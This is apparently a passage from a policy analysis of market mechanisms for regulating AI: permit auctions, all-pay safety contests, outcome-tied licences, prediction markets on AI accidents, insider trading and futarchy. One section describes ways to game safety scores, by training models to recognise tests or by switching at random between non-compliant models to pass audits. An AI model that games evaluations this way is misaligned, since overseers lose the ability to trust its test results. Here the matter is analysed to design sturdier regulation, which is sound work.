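An auction of all 100 permits also leaves A with none at the start. If B bids what permits are worth to it and A knows this, A does best by buying 46.7 permits at $6.67 each. The government then collects $667 instead of $3,000, and B gets more than half of the permits even though it values compute less. B might bid higher if it expected to resell some of them to A. The total stays at 100 units either way, so A's market power reduces public revenue but does not loosen the cap.

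Collusion is also easier with few bidders. In an American spectrum auction of 1996–97, the phone company U.S. West wanted its rival McLeod to stop bidding for lot 378, a licence for Rochester, Minnesota. It outbid McLeod for two licences in Iowa with offers that ended in the lot number, $313,378 and $62,378, and McLeod understood and stopped bidding for Rochester. Sealed bids would make such signals harder to send, but bidders can also combine before the auction. Switzerland offered four mobile licences in 2000 and initially had nine bidders, but some combined their bids and others withdrew, so only four were left when the auction began. The licences raised about €20 per resident, compared with €650 in Britain the same year.

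A lab might also buy a licence just to keep it from a competitor. Suppose a lab would earn $10 billion as the only seller of frontier models, but if a newcomer entered, each would earn $4 billion. The newcomer would pay up to $4 billion for the last available licence. The incumbent would pay up to $6 billion, the profit it would otherwise lose, and leave the licence unused.

Hoarding may have a safety advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which an industry with a fixed pool of resources spends more of it on speed when it is divided among more companies. A small number of licences might therefore slow the race, although the remaining labs would not necessarily be the most careful ones.

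American regulators used to limit how much spectrum one company could hold in an area, and they still require many licence holders to build a network or lose the licence. Purchase limits could work for AI too. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would be riskier, because it might push a lab into a training run it would otherwise have postponed.

### Making approval a contest

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, whether or not it wins. An architecture competition is similar, because the losing firms also pay for their designs. In a standard textbook version, two bidders compete for a prize. Each knows its own value for the prize, but knows only that its rival's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its bid alone, a bidder that values the prize at v million dollars spends v²/200 million. A bidder that values it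 at $80 million spends $32 million and wins 80% of the time, for an average gain of $32 million. One that values it at $40 million spends only $8 million.

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to safety approval. The regulator sets a minimum safety score. Each company decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then submits it. The regulator rejects any model below the minimum and pairs the rest at random. The company with the safer model in each pair wins a bonus, such as a tax credit or a faster review. Every company that meets the minimum may release its model, even if it loses the comparison.

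Under a minimum standard alone, every company would spend just enough to pass, or stay out if its model would not earn that much. With the bonus, the equilibrium spending is

b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

Here p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the company thinks the bonus is worth, and F(z) is the share of rivals that value the bonus at less than z. The company spends p to pass, plus the amount given by the remaining terms, which is what it would bid in an ordinary all-pay auction for the bonus.

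In one case that Bornstein and colleagues solve, companies' total values are spread evenly, and the bonus makes up between zero and half of each company's total. Suppose the highest total is $100 million and passing costs $50 million. A company that values release at $60 million and the bonus at $20 million will spend about $55.5 million on safety. It beats 55% of its rivals, so the bonus is worth about $11.1 million to it on average. Half of this covers the extra spending, and the other half is profit.

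Taxpayers would have to fund a bonus paid in tax credits. Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain has the same trade-off, since subsidies increase both safety spending and profits but require more public money. Offering faster review instead might cost the government less but could give evaluators less time to find problems.

The bonus has little effect on companies that don't value it much. In the same example, a company that values it at $2 million would spend only about $55,000 more than the minimum. If the main danger comes from the least safe model on the market, the public still depends almost entirely on the minimum standard for protection.

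### What the claimed gains measure

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction increases safety by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%. Both figures come from a simulation of 100,000 companies with randomly drawn values, which bid according to the formulas. The gains are largest when passing is moderately expensive. If passing costs almost nothing, or almost as much as the most valuable model could earn, the auction does no better than a minimum standard.

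The 20% is an increase in spending on safety, and the gain in safety could be much smaller. In the model, more spending always raises the score, but Bornstein and colleagues do not specify by how much. If doubling the score cost 16 times as much, 20% more spending would raise the score by less than 5%.

The simulation also compares the auction with a minimum standard that pays no bonus, so it doesn't show that the contest is the best use of the bonus money. In the example above, the regulator could raise the standard until passing cost $55.5 million and give every company that passed a subsidy worth $11.1 million. The company would spend the same amount on safety and make the same profit. The contest has an advantage over such a subsidy when companies differ and the regulator doesn't know how much each one could afford to spend, but the simulation doesn't compare the two.

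Higher participation doesn't necessarily improve safety either. In the auction model, a company must participate to release an AI model, so 15% more participation means more approved AI models on the market. Customers may benefit, but the extra AI models add to the total risk if the minimum standard is too low.

The formulas are also slightly inconsistent about who takes part. They treat every company as a possible rival if its total value exceeds the cost of passing. But some of those companies would stay out, because much of their total value is a bonus they might not win. The calculated bids are therefore only approximately the best response to the companies that do take part.

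In 2026 Bornstein and colleagues published a revised version, *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*, which replaces "safety" with "compliance" but reports the same headline gains. An expanded version of the analysis tests the assumption that compliance costs money with an experiment on real data. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify people's gender and varied the share of training data from minority groups. As that share rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting more data costs more, so the result supports the assumption for one kind of fairness. Nobody knows whether preventing a language model from helping with cyberattacks would follow a similar pattern.

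The expanded version also lets companies enter repeatedly. A company gains only once from releasing its model but can win the bonus several times, so it has a reason to submit the model before training is finished. Bornstein and colleagues suggest limiting the number of submissions or auctions.

Even repeated auctions do not account for the race to release a model first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of being first can weaken the incentive to be safe. If the extra $5.5 million of safety work in the earlier example also delayed the release by a month, and the company lost $10 million in sales, the total cost would be $15.5 million. That is more than the $11.1 million the bonus is worth on average, so the company would do better to aim only for the minimum.

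Many AI products have more than one developer, which further complicates auctions. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak minimum standard for the second company alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. This could happen if the first company leaves the safety work to the second. An approval auction open only to companies that adapt models would have to avoid the same problem.

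### If companies can game the score

Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of the safety tests to future work. They suggest giving the regulator access to each AI model, with audits and the threat of legal action to keep companies honest. They assume that companies and the regulator test on the same kind of data, so companies know roughly what to expect.

The spending formula predicts how much a company will spend to raise its score, but that spending may not make its models safer. If training a model to recognise the tests raises its score at half the cost of making it safer, a company that cares only about winning will train it to recognise the tests. The regulator would see scores rise across the industry, while the models might be no safer. Companies can also cheat on a minimum standard, but they have no incentive to raise their scores further once they pass. In a contest, each extra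 point improves a company's chance of a bonus, and an honest company will lose most of its comparisons with companies that cheat.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies how to make non-compliance unprofitable when a regulator can see only a model's answers. A company would pay an entry fee and choose a licence that ties the price it may charge to the model's test results. Suppose the fee is $10 million, and the licence lets the company earn $11 million if its model passes a random test and nothing if it fails. A compliant model that passes 95% of the time earns $10.45 million on average, so the company enters the market. A non-compliant model that passes 80% of the time earns $8.8 million on average, so the company stays out. Because the company pays the fee in advance, it cannot escape the cost through bankruptcy. But a company that overestimates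 its model's chance of passing may still enter.

Singh and colleagues prove that such licences can separate compliant from non-compliant companies only if the rules treat any random mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant. Otherwise, a company can pass by switching randomly between non-compliant models.

Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 10% for each of two groups of users. A company has one model with an error rate of 0% for the first group and 18% for the second, and another with the reverse. Both break the rule. But if the company sends each question to one of them at random, with equal probability, the error rate is 9% for both groups and the company passes. A regulator could treat every such mixture as a violation, but it would then have to reject an honest company whose single model has a 9% error rate for both groups, because the test results would look the same.

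Checklists of several requirements often have this weakness, even if the regulator could enforce each requirement separately. A limit on the average error rate across all users avoids it, because mixing two models that exceed the limit cannot bring the average below it. But a model could meet a 10% average limit while making errors 18% of the time for one of the two groups.

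## Can prediction markets tell a regulator how dangerous AI is?

Risk-weighted permits and scoring auctions both need someone to estimate how dangerous a lab is, and developers have good reason to influence that person. A prediction market takes its estimate from people who lose money when they are wrong. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), American exchanges handled more than $25 billion of trades in event contracts, the legal name for prediction-market bets, in 2025. Very little of that trading concerned the dangers of AI.

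### How a price becomes a probability

In the earlier example, a $1 contract on a billion-dollar AI accident costs 4 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% expects to make 6 cents on each contract, so she buys and pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks the chance is 1% sells and pushes it down. The price stops moving when neither side wants to trade more.

That price is an average of traders' opinions, weighted by their money. Under a standard assumption about how traders handle risk (logarithmic utility), a trader with $9,000 who puts the probability at 2% and another with $1,000 who puts it at 22% produce a price of 4 cents. This weighting helps accuracy if the richer traders got rich by forecasting well.

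Contracts that pay out after a disaster also trade at a premium, because they work as insurance. If a dollar is worth twice as much to traders after an AI catastrophe as before it, they will pay about 7.7 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe with a 4% probability occurs. A regulator that read the price as a probability would overestimate the danger.

### Keeping a thin market open

A buyer needs a seller, and on an obscure question about AI safety there may be none for days. In the early 2000s the economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker that always quotes a price. It keeps count of q_i, the number of contracts it has sold on each outcome i, and calculates

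C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of a tiny additional amount of outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

The prices of all the outcomes always add up to $1. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move a price.

With b at $10,000, contracts on a yes-or-no question open at 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 80% will buy Yes contracts until the price reaches 80 cents, which takes about 13,900 contracts and costs $9,163. She makes $4,700 if the event happens and loses $9,163 if it doesn't.

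When the market maker starts from equal prices, the most it can lose is b ln n for n outcomes, which is $6,931 here. The sponsor pays that money for information. The market maker can lose more if it opens at a low price. At 4 cents, it can lose b ln 25, or about $32,000, if the accident happens. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, instead match buyers with sellers, so their less popular questions can go without trades.

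### What a regulator could do with a price

The least risky way for a regulator to use a prediction market is to check a developer's own forecast. If a lab puts the chance of a serious accident at 0.5% and the market price implies 4%, the regulator can ask for the evidence behind the lower figure. If the market price is wrong, the lab has only had to do some extra paperwork.

A price could also trigger an inspection, but traders would anticipate it. Suppose the chance of an accident is 10% without an inspection and 2% with one, and the regulator inspects whenever the price passes 5 cents. If traders expect an inspection, the contract is worth 2 cents, which is too low to trigger one. If they expect no inspection, it is worth 10 cents, which triggers one, so no price is consistent with the rule. Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this problem for bank supervision in *Market-Based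 Corrective Actions* (2010). To avoid it, the regulator could ask traders whether an inspection would find a serious breach, and cancel all trades on labs that nobody inspects. It would then inspect a few labs at random, so that traders have a reason to price every lab accurately.

The most ambitious use of a prediction market would be to set the risk weight on a permit from the market's price. The regulator would not have to judge each model, but every developer would have a direct financial interest in keeping that price low.

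### How accurate are the forecasts?

Prediction markets have their longest record in elections. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, with 964 polls over five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time. But a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, and Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien (2008) found that polls were more accurate than the market after adjusting for how polls usually drift before an election.

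Markets do less well when compared with well-organised panels of forecasters. In a US government forecasting tournament, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities on 261 geopolitical questions. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities, but less accurate than teams of forecasters when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

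This matters for AI because much AI forecasting happens without trading. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, distinguish betting markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket from platforms such as Metaculus, where users state probabilities and earn a reputation for accuracy. Forecasting on Metaculus ties up no money and offers insiders no large payout, but a user with strong evidence that the crowd is wrong gains little by correcting it.

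Real-money prices are least reliable for unlikely events, where a safety regulator would need them most. In a study of Kalshi, Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan (2025) found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. At that rate, a 5-cent contract pays out about 2% of the time. This may be partly because betting against unlikely events is unattractive. For a contract lasting a year, a seller who wants a 5% return has to charge almost 5 cents even if the event is impossible, because the exchange holds the rest of the dollar until the contract settles.

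The best-documented test of forecasts about AI used panels rather than markets. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median answer was 2.3%, and the AI experts' was 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level results in July 2025. One surprise doesn't show that a forecast was wrong, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks.

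Prediction markets on AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly covered release dates and rankings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, traders reacted within hours, and the price of a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell steeply. The contract settled on a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer, so even a fast, accurate price gives a regulator no information about how dangerous AI is.

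Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed firm, and found that the mean squared error of market prices was up to 25% lower than that of the firms' expert forecasts. Prices at Google were too optimistic about the company. Google later built a second market, in which more than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions, according to Dardaman and Gupta. An AI lab could run a market among its staff on whether its next model will fail a safety test, and a regulator could ask to see the price. But if staff knew the regulator was looking, some might worry that their trades could hurt the company.

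AI systems can forecast too. Danny Halawi and colleagues (2024) built one that scored 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd on the same questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. By October 2025, the best language model scored 0.101 on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and the institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026. These systems could trade cheaply on thousands of questions that people would ignore. But a hundred traders that all consult the same model provide only one independent forecast, and that model's forecasts might be systematically wrong about the risks it poses.

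### A contract that pays nobody

A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to its buyer, because nobody will be alive to collect. A seller can accept any price above the cost of tying up the money without losing anything. If traders understand this, the price will be the same whether they think the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 50%.

Even if a contract can pay out, a long wait for the payment pushes its price below the probability of the event. At 5% interest, $1 paid in 14 years is worth about 50 cents today. If the event has a 50% chance of happening, a contract that pays that $1 is worth about 25 cents, and someone who reads its price as a probability will estimate the risk at about 25%, half its actual level.

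In practice the price might not settle at 25 cents either. Exchanges usually require the two sides to put up the full dollar between them. If the buyer of Yes pays 25 cents, the buyer of No has to pay 75 cents for a claim that is also worth only 25 cents. The two will trade only if their confidence adds up to 198%, with one 99% sure that the event will happen and the other 99% sure that it won't. Anyone with a moderate view would do better leaving the money in a savings account.

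Paying interest on the stakes largely solves this. Kalshi began paying about 4% on open positions in 2024. If the stakes earned 4% a year and the winner received the interest, a trader who put the probability at 57% could bet against one who put it at 43%. Interest doesn't help with bets on extinction, because there would still be nobody to pay.

A pessimist can't collect on a bet after the world ends, but a loan-style bet avoids this problem by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The terms imply a probability of doom, but it depends heavily on the interest rate. If money would otherwise earn 2% a year after inflation, the two sides break even when the chance of doom is 35%. If it would earn 5%, they break even when the chance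 is 6%. The lender also has to trust a borrower who expects to spend the money before the world ends, which limits how large such a market could grow.

### Asking about next year instead

A regulator could ask about events that might come before a catastrophe, such as whether a lab will report this year that a model copied itself without permission. These contracts settle quickly, and traders can collect their winnings, which they might not live to do after a catastrophe. They also build a track record, so the regulator can check whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

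It is hard to infer the risk of catastrophe from a forecast of a proxy event. If traders put the chance of an unauthorised copy at 20%, the regulator still has to estimate how often such an incident leads to disaster, and no market can settle that question before a disaster happens. A good short-term forecasting record also doesn't show whom to trust on the long-term question. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. When the institute later checked the short-term forecasts, it found little relation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on extinction.

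Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish look for the answer in a much bigger market. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they argue that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so lenders will demand higher interest. A simplified version of the standard formula is

r = ρ + x + γ·g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Adding a 3% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 6%. In early 2023 long-term rates were low, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect AI to transform or destroy the world within a few decades.

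Bonds are attractive because an investor who fears a catastrophe can profit before it happens, by betting that interest rates will rise as others come to share the fear. But growth of 5% with no extinction risk also gives a rate of 6%. High rates could therefore indicate that investors expect a drastic change without showing whether they expect prosperity or extinction. Government borrowing and central banks also move rates. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term American yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, which in their model means that investors expected slower growth or saw less chance of either extreme.

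### Pushing the price down

A developer that wants the market to show a low risk can push the price down by buying No. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter (2006) tested manipulation in a laboratory market where traders held different clues about an asset's value. They paid some traders a bonus that grew with the price. Those traders bid higher, but the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without the bonuses. Other traders can profit by trading against a manipulator, and that opportunity can attract better-informed traders.

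Outside the laboratory, the results are mixed. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed large random trades in the Iowa market during the 2000 election, and prices soon returned to about their earlier level. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found from the records of the exchange Intrade that one trader lost nearly $4 million betting on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks of the 2012 campaign. Throughout that period, Intrade's prices implied a higher chance of a Romney win than its competitors' prices did. Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) randomly shifted the price in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and could still detect the effect 60 days later. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and in those where people could check the price against an outside forecast.

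A market on one lab's safety would probably have few traders and no outside forecast. With Hanson's market maker and b at $1 million, a developer could push the accident price from 4 cents to 1 cent by staking $1.4 million on No. If the true chance is 4%, its expected loss is only about $26,000, because it will usually get the stake back with a small profit. If other traders restored the price every day and the developer pushed it down again each time, its expected loss over a year would be $9.5 million, though its stakes would add up to about $500 million. In the earlier example, a lower risk weight saved a developer $70 million, so if a rule converted this price directly into a risk weight, the price would be worth manipulating even if other traders kept correcting it.

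### Who rules on the outcome?

Someone has to decide whether the event that traders bet on happened. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. In March 2025, these voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had signed nothing. A single holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket said the ruling went against its users' expectations, but it did not refund the losers.

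Prediction-market contracts on AI accidents could be hard to settle. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write part of a computer virus that does an estimated $1.2 billion of damage, traders could disagree about whether an AI system caused the damage and how large it was. Contracts could instead settle on the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require from developers. The outcome would then be easy to check, but it would depend on whether the developer filed a report.

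### Trading on a laboratory's secrets

The people who know most about an AI model work for the company that built it, and some of them seem to have traded in prediction markets. In December 2025 a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Nobody has shown publicly who owned the accounts. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes an analysis in which the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm looked for signs such as new accounts and unusually large bets, but lucky outsiders can show the same signs.

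In early 2026, OpenAI told staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which cites WIRED. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades.

A case at Google involves much larger sums, although it concerns search rankings rather than AI. In May 2026 prosecutors charged the engineer Michele Spagnuolo with using internal data to bet on the year's most-searched people. They say he risked about $2.75 million and made $1.2 million, according to CoinGeek's *Google worker faces charges over $1.2M in Polymarket trades*. KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) calls this the second known federal criminal case over prediction-market trades. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.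 Their defence is that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

A regulator might welcome insiders, since an engineer who knows that a lab has hidden a failed safety test can move the price towards the truth by trading. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders for the "signal" they provide. But insiders make trading more expensive for outsiders. Suppose a dealer thinks a lab is as likely as not to release a model this month, and he trades a contract that pays $1 if it does. If a fifth of his customers know the answer and the rest buy or sell at random, a buy order raises the chance to 60% and a sell order lowers it to 40%. To break even, he has to sell at 60 cents and buy at 40, and most outsiders won't trade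 at those prices.

American law bans some of this trading. In February 2026 the CFTC's enforcement staff warned that they could pursue anyone who misuses confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, according to the law firm King & Spalding. *Prediction Market Surveillance*, published on JD Supra, notes that the rule they rely on does not expressly prohibit insider trading, because futures markets have always depended on traders with important information. A farmer, for example, may trade on what he knows about his own harvest. Similarly, a lab might be free to trade on its own secrets even if its engineers could not. This would favour the party with the strongest interest in a low price.

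The exchanges also have their own rules. Kalshi fined an editor who did not cooperate with its investigation $20,397.58, which included his $5,397.58 profit, and suspended him for two years. Polymarket has rewritten its rules to bar people from trading contracts on which they might have confidential information, according to the Associated Press' *Google Employee Charged with Stealing Search Data To Make $1.2 Million*. Anonymous accounts make this ban hard to enforce. A CFTC reporting rule will require registered exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The new reporting regime starts on 29 January 2027, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, but some requirements start later, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

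A whistleblower channel could give the regulator the same information without a market. The engineer would report the hidden test directly and could also explain what went wrong.

### Betting on an accident one can cause

Someone who buys 1 million accident contracts at 4 cents each pays $40,000 and collects $1 million if the accident happens. An employee who can switch off a safeguard could buy the contracts and then cause the accident. The law firm Katten describes two less serious Kalshi disciplinary cases, in which traders allegedly knew the outcome in advance, in some instances because they could control it.

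The reward for sabotage grows with the size of the market. With Hanson's market maker, a larger b makes the price more expensive to manipulate, but it also increases that reward. The table assumes that the accident contract starts at 4 cents and that 4% is the true probability.

| b | Expected cost of pushing the price down to 1 cent once | Most that traders can win from the market maker if the accident happens |
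|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $259 | $32,000 |
| $1 million | $26,000 | $3.2 million |
| $100 million | $2.6 million | $322 million |

No value of b prevents both manipulation and sabotage. If b is $10,000, few people would risk prison to cause a billion-dollar accident, but almost anyone could afford to distort the price. If b is $100 million, the price would be harder to distort, but a criminal group might decide that causing the accident was worth it.

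Position limits and identity checks reduce the danger, although a saboteur can recruit friends to trade. The regulator could also let lab employees bet only that no accident will happen. That would keep some of their knowledge in the price and give them another reason to be careful. But an employee who expected an accident could signal that expectation only by not trading.

### What American law allows

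The CFTC can ban an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law, if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. According to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026), it approved a final rule on 4 December 2026 on how it will decide, and the rule takes effect 60 days after publication. The CFTC will weigh benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information. A review must start within 10 days of a contract's listing and can last up to 90 days.

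How this applies to AI depends on what "involves" means. Under the June proposal, a contract involves an activity only if an event within that activity determines the payout. A contract on an attack on ships in the Strait of Hormuz would involve war or terrorism, while one on how much oil passes through the strait would not. By the same reasoning, the CFTC could review a contract on terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, and probably one on an AI-assisted cyberattack, since hacking is a crime. A contract on insurers' total losses from AI accidents would probably fall outside the list. The National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* points out that exchanges must also list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation. A contract on a single lab's conduct might fail that test.

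Congress may go further. On 19 November the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* reports that the House has until 3 January to approve it. If it becomes law, exchanges probably could not list contracts on how many people an AI accident kills, but contracts on financial losses might still be allowed.

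Political objections have stopped such markets before. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market in Middle Eastern politics that Hanson had helped design, a day after senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. More recently, Polymarket removed a market on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated after criticism on social media. A regulator that sponsored a market on deaths caused by AI should expect the same reaction.

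Courts have also disagreed about who regulates these exchanges, which several states consider illegal gambling businesses. The final rule defines "gaming" as the game itself rather than the bet on it, which Kalshi's general counsel expects to help the exchanges in court, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The dispute is mainly about sport, but if the states win, an exchange could lose much of the business that pays for its smaller markets. Singapore, India, Brazil and several other countries have banned or restricted Polymarket, so a regulator there might need a change in the law, or a platform without trading.

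## Could conditional markets choose AI policy?

Robin Hanson proposed futarchy in 2000 as a form of government in which voters choose the goals and conditional markets choose the policies. The markets' choices would be binding, whereas a regulator can ignore a prediction market used only for advice. Hanson's *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013) works through 33 design problems and argues that the idea is plausible enough to test.

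In *Futarchy*, Hanson observes that countries often adopt policies that well-informed people had good reasons to oppose at the time. Giving those people power might not help, since they could use it for themselves, whereas a market rewards them only for being right. His basic rule is that a proposal becomes law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would raise national welfare. He suggests that government agencies first use markets for advice, and that a country consider changing its constitution only if this works.

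### From a goal to a decision

A regulator could apply the same method to a narrower question, such as whether to delay the release of an AI model by six months. It would first define the outcome, for example a serious incident during the model's first year on the market. Counting from the release date matters because, over a fixed two-year period, a six-month delay would cut the model's time on the market by a quarter, and delay would look safer for that reason alone.

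The regulator would then open two conditional markets, one for delaying the model and one for releasing it immediately. Contracts in both markets pay $1 if the incident happens. If the delay contract costs 9 cents and the release contract costs 17 cents, the regulator delays the model and the exchange refunds everyone who traded in the release market. The delay market stays open until a year after the model's release and then pays out.

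### Why delay can look dangerous

Suppose the regulator doesn't yet follow the prices. It tests each model privately and delays its release only if the test goes badly, which happens half the time. Delay halves the risk whatever the test result, because the developer can use the time to fix problems.

| Private test | Incident risk if released now | Incident risk if delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 30% | 15% |
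| Good | 4% | 2% |

Traders cannot see the test result, but they know how the regulator behaves. They would take a delay as a sign that the test went badly and a release as a sign that it went well, so the delay contract trades at 15 cents and the release contract at 4 cents. Someone who read these prices as the effects of the decision would conclude that delay almost quadruples the risk.

If the regulator decided by flipping a coin, half of the models in each group would have bad results. The prices would then be 8.5 cents for delay and 17 cents for release, which would correctly reflect that delay halves the risk. Under the regulator's usual practice, the prices are 15 cents for delay and 4 cents for release, and the average risk is 9.5%. If those misleading prices led a legislature to abolish delays, the risk would rise to 17%.

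The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), compares this mistake to a common one in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D has only a small effect. Similarly, the market estimates P(incident | delay), the risk among models that the regulator delays, but the regulator needs P(incident | do(delay)), the risk if it delays a model regardless of the test. In the example, these are 15% and 8.5% respectively. Dynomight credits a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, with first making the point in full generality.

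Hanson has long acknowledged the problem, which he calls decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it arises only when decision makers act on information that the prices don't reflect. To avoid it, they can publish the information, let people who have it trade, or let the market make the decision. If the regulator in the example published a bad test result before trading began, the prices would be 15 cents for delay and 30 cents for release, and traders would compare the two options correctly.

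Hanson also thinks the bias rarely makes prices favour the wrong choice. In his worst-case example, a company's board knows exactly what its shares will be worth if it keeps or dismisses the chief executive, while traders know only a range of possible values. The prices favour keeping the chief executive even though the traders' own information favours dismissal. Most of the other cases he plots don't produce this reversal. But AI regulation may often resemble the worst case, because evaluators keep many results confidential. Publishing a test that shows how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers, and letting evaluators trade would bring back the problems of insider trading.

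### Putting the market in charge

If the regulator promises to follow the prices, a private test can influence the decision only through trading. Dynomight argues that this still doesn't make the prices reliable, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if the coin is tossed and lands heads. The organisers will toss only the coin with the more expensive contract and refund everyone who bet on the other.

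Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. But if traders expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails, coin B's contract is worth almost $1. If it always lands heads, the price will stay high and the contract will pay out. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and buyers will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, tried this with a rule that revealed coin B's type a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of coin B rose to about 90%. But in a later post, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Dynomight conceded that the prices were right by the time the market closed.

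A commenter on Dynomight's original post concludes that the prices of unlikely options may be wrong while the market still picks the best one. Suppose patients use a market to choose a cancer treatment, and amputating the left leg is the best option only if a scan gives a very unusual result. Traders will buy the amputation contract before the scan because they expect a refund if the result is normal. But if amputation were about to be chosen without a scan, they would sell.

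This defence fails if nobody knows when the market will close. In Dynomight's revised example, each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the organisers reveal coin B's type. The two events are equally likely to come first. If the market closes first, the organisers toss B, which has a 59% chance of heads. If they reveal its type first, the contract pays $1 with a 59% chance and otherwise refunds its price, U. The break-even price is therefore

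U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41·U)

This gives a price of about 74 cents, so the market selects coin B if it closes before the truth is known. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. If B had only a 50% chance of always landing heads, its contract would still trade at about 67 cents, higher than coin A's, even though A would be 10 points more likely to land heads.

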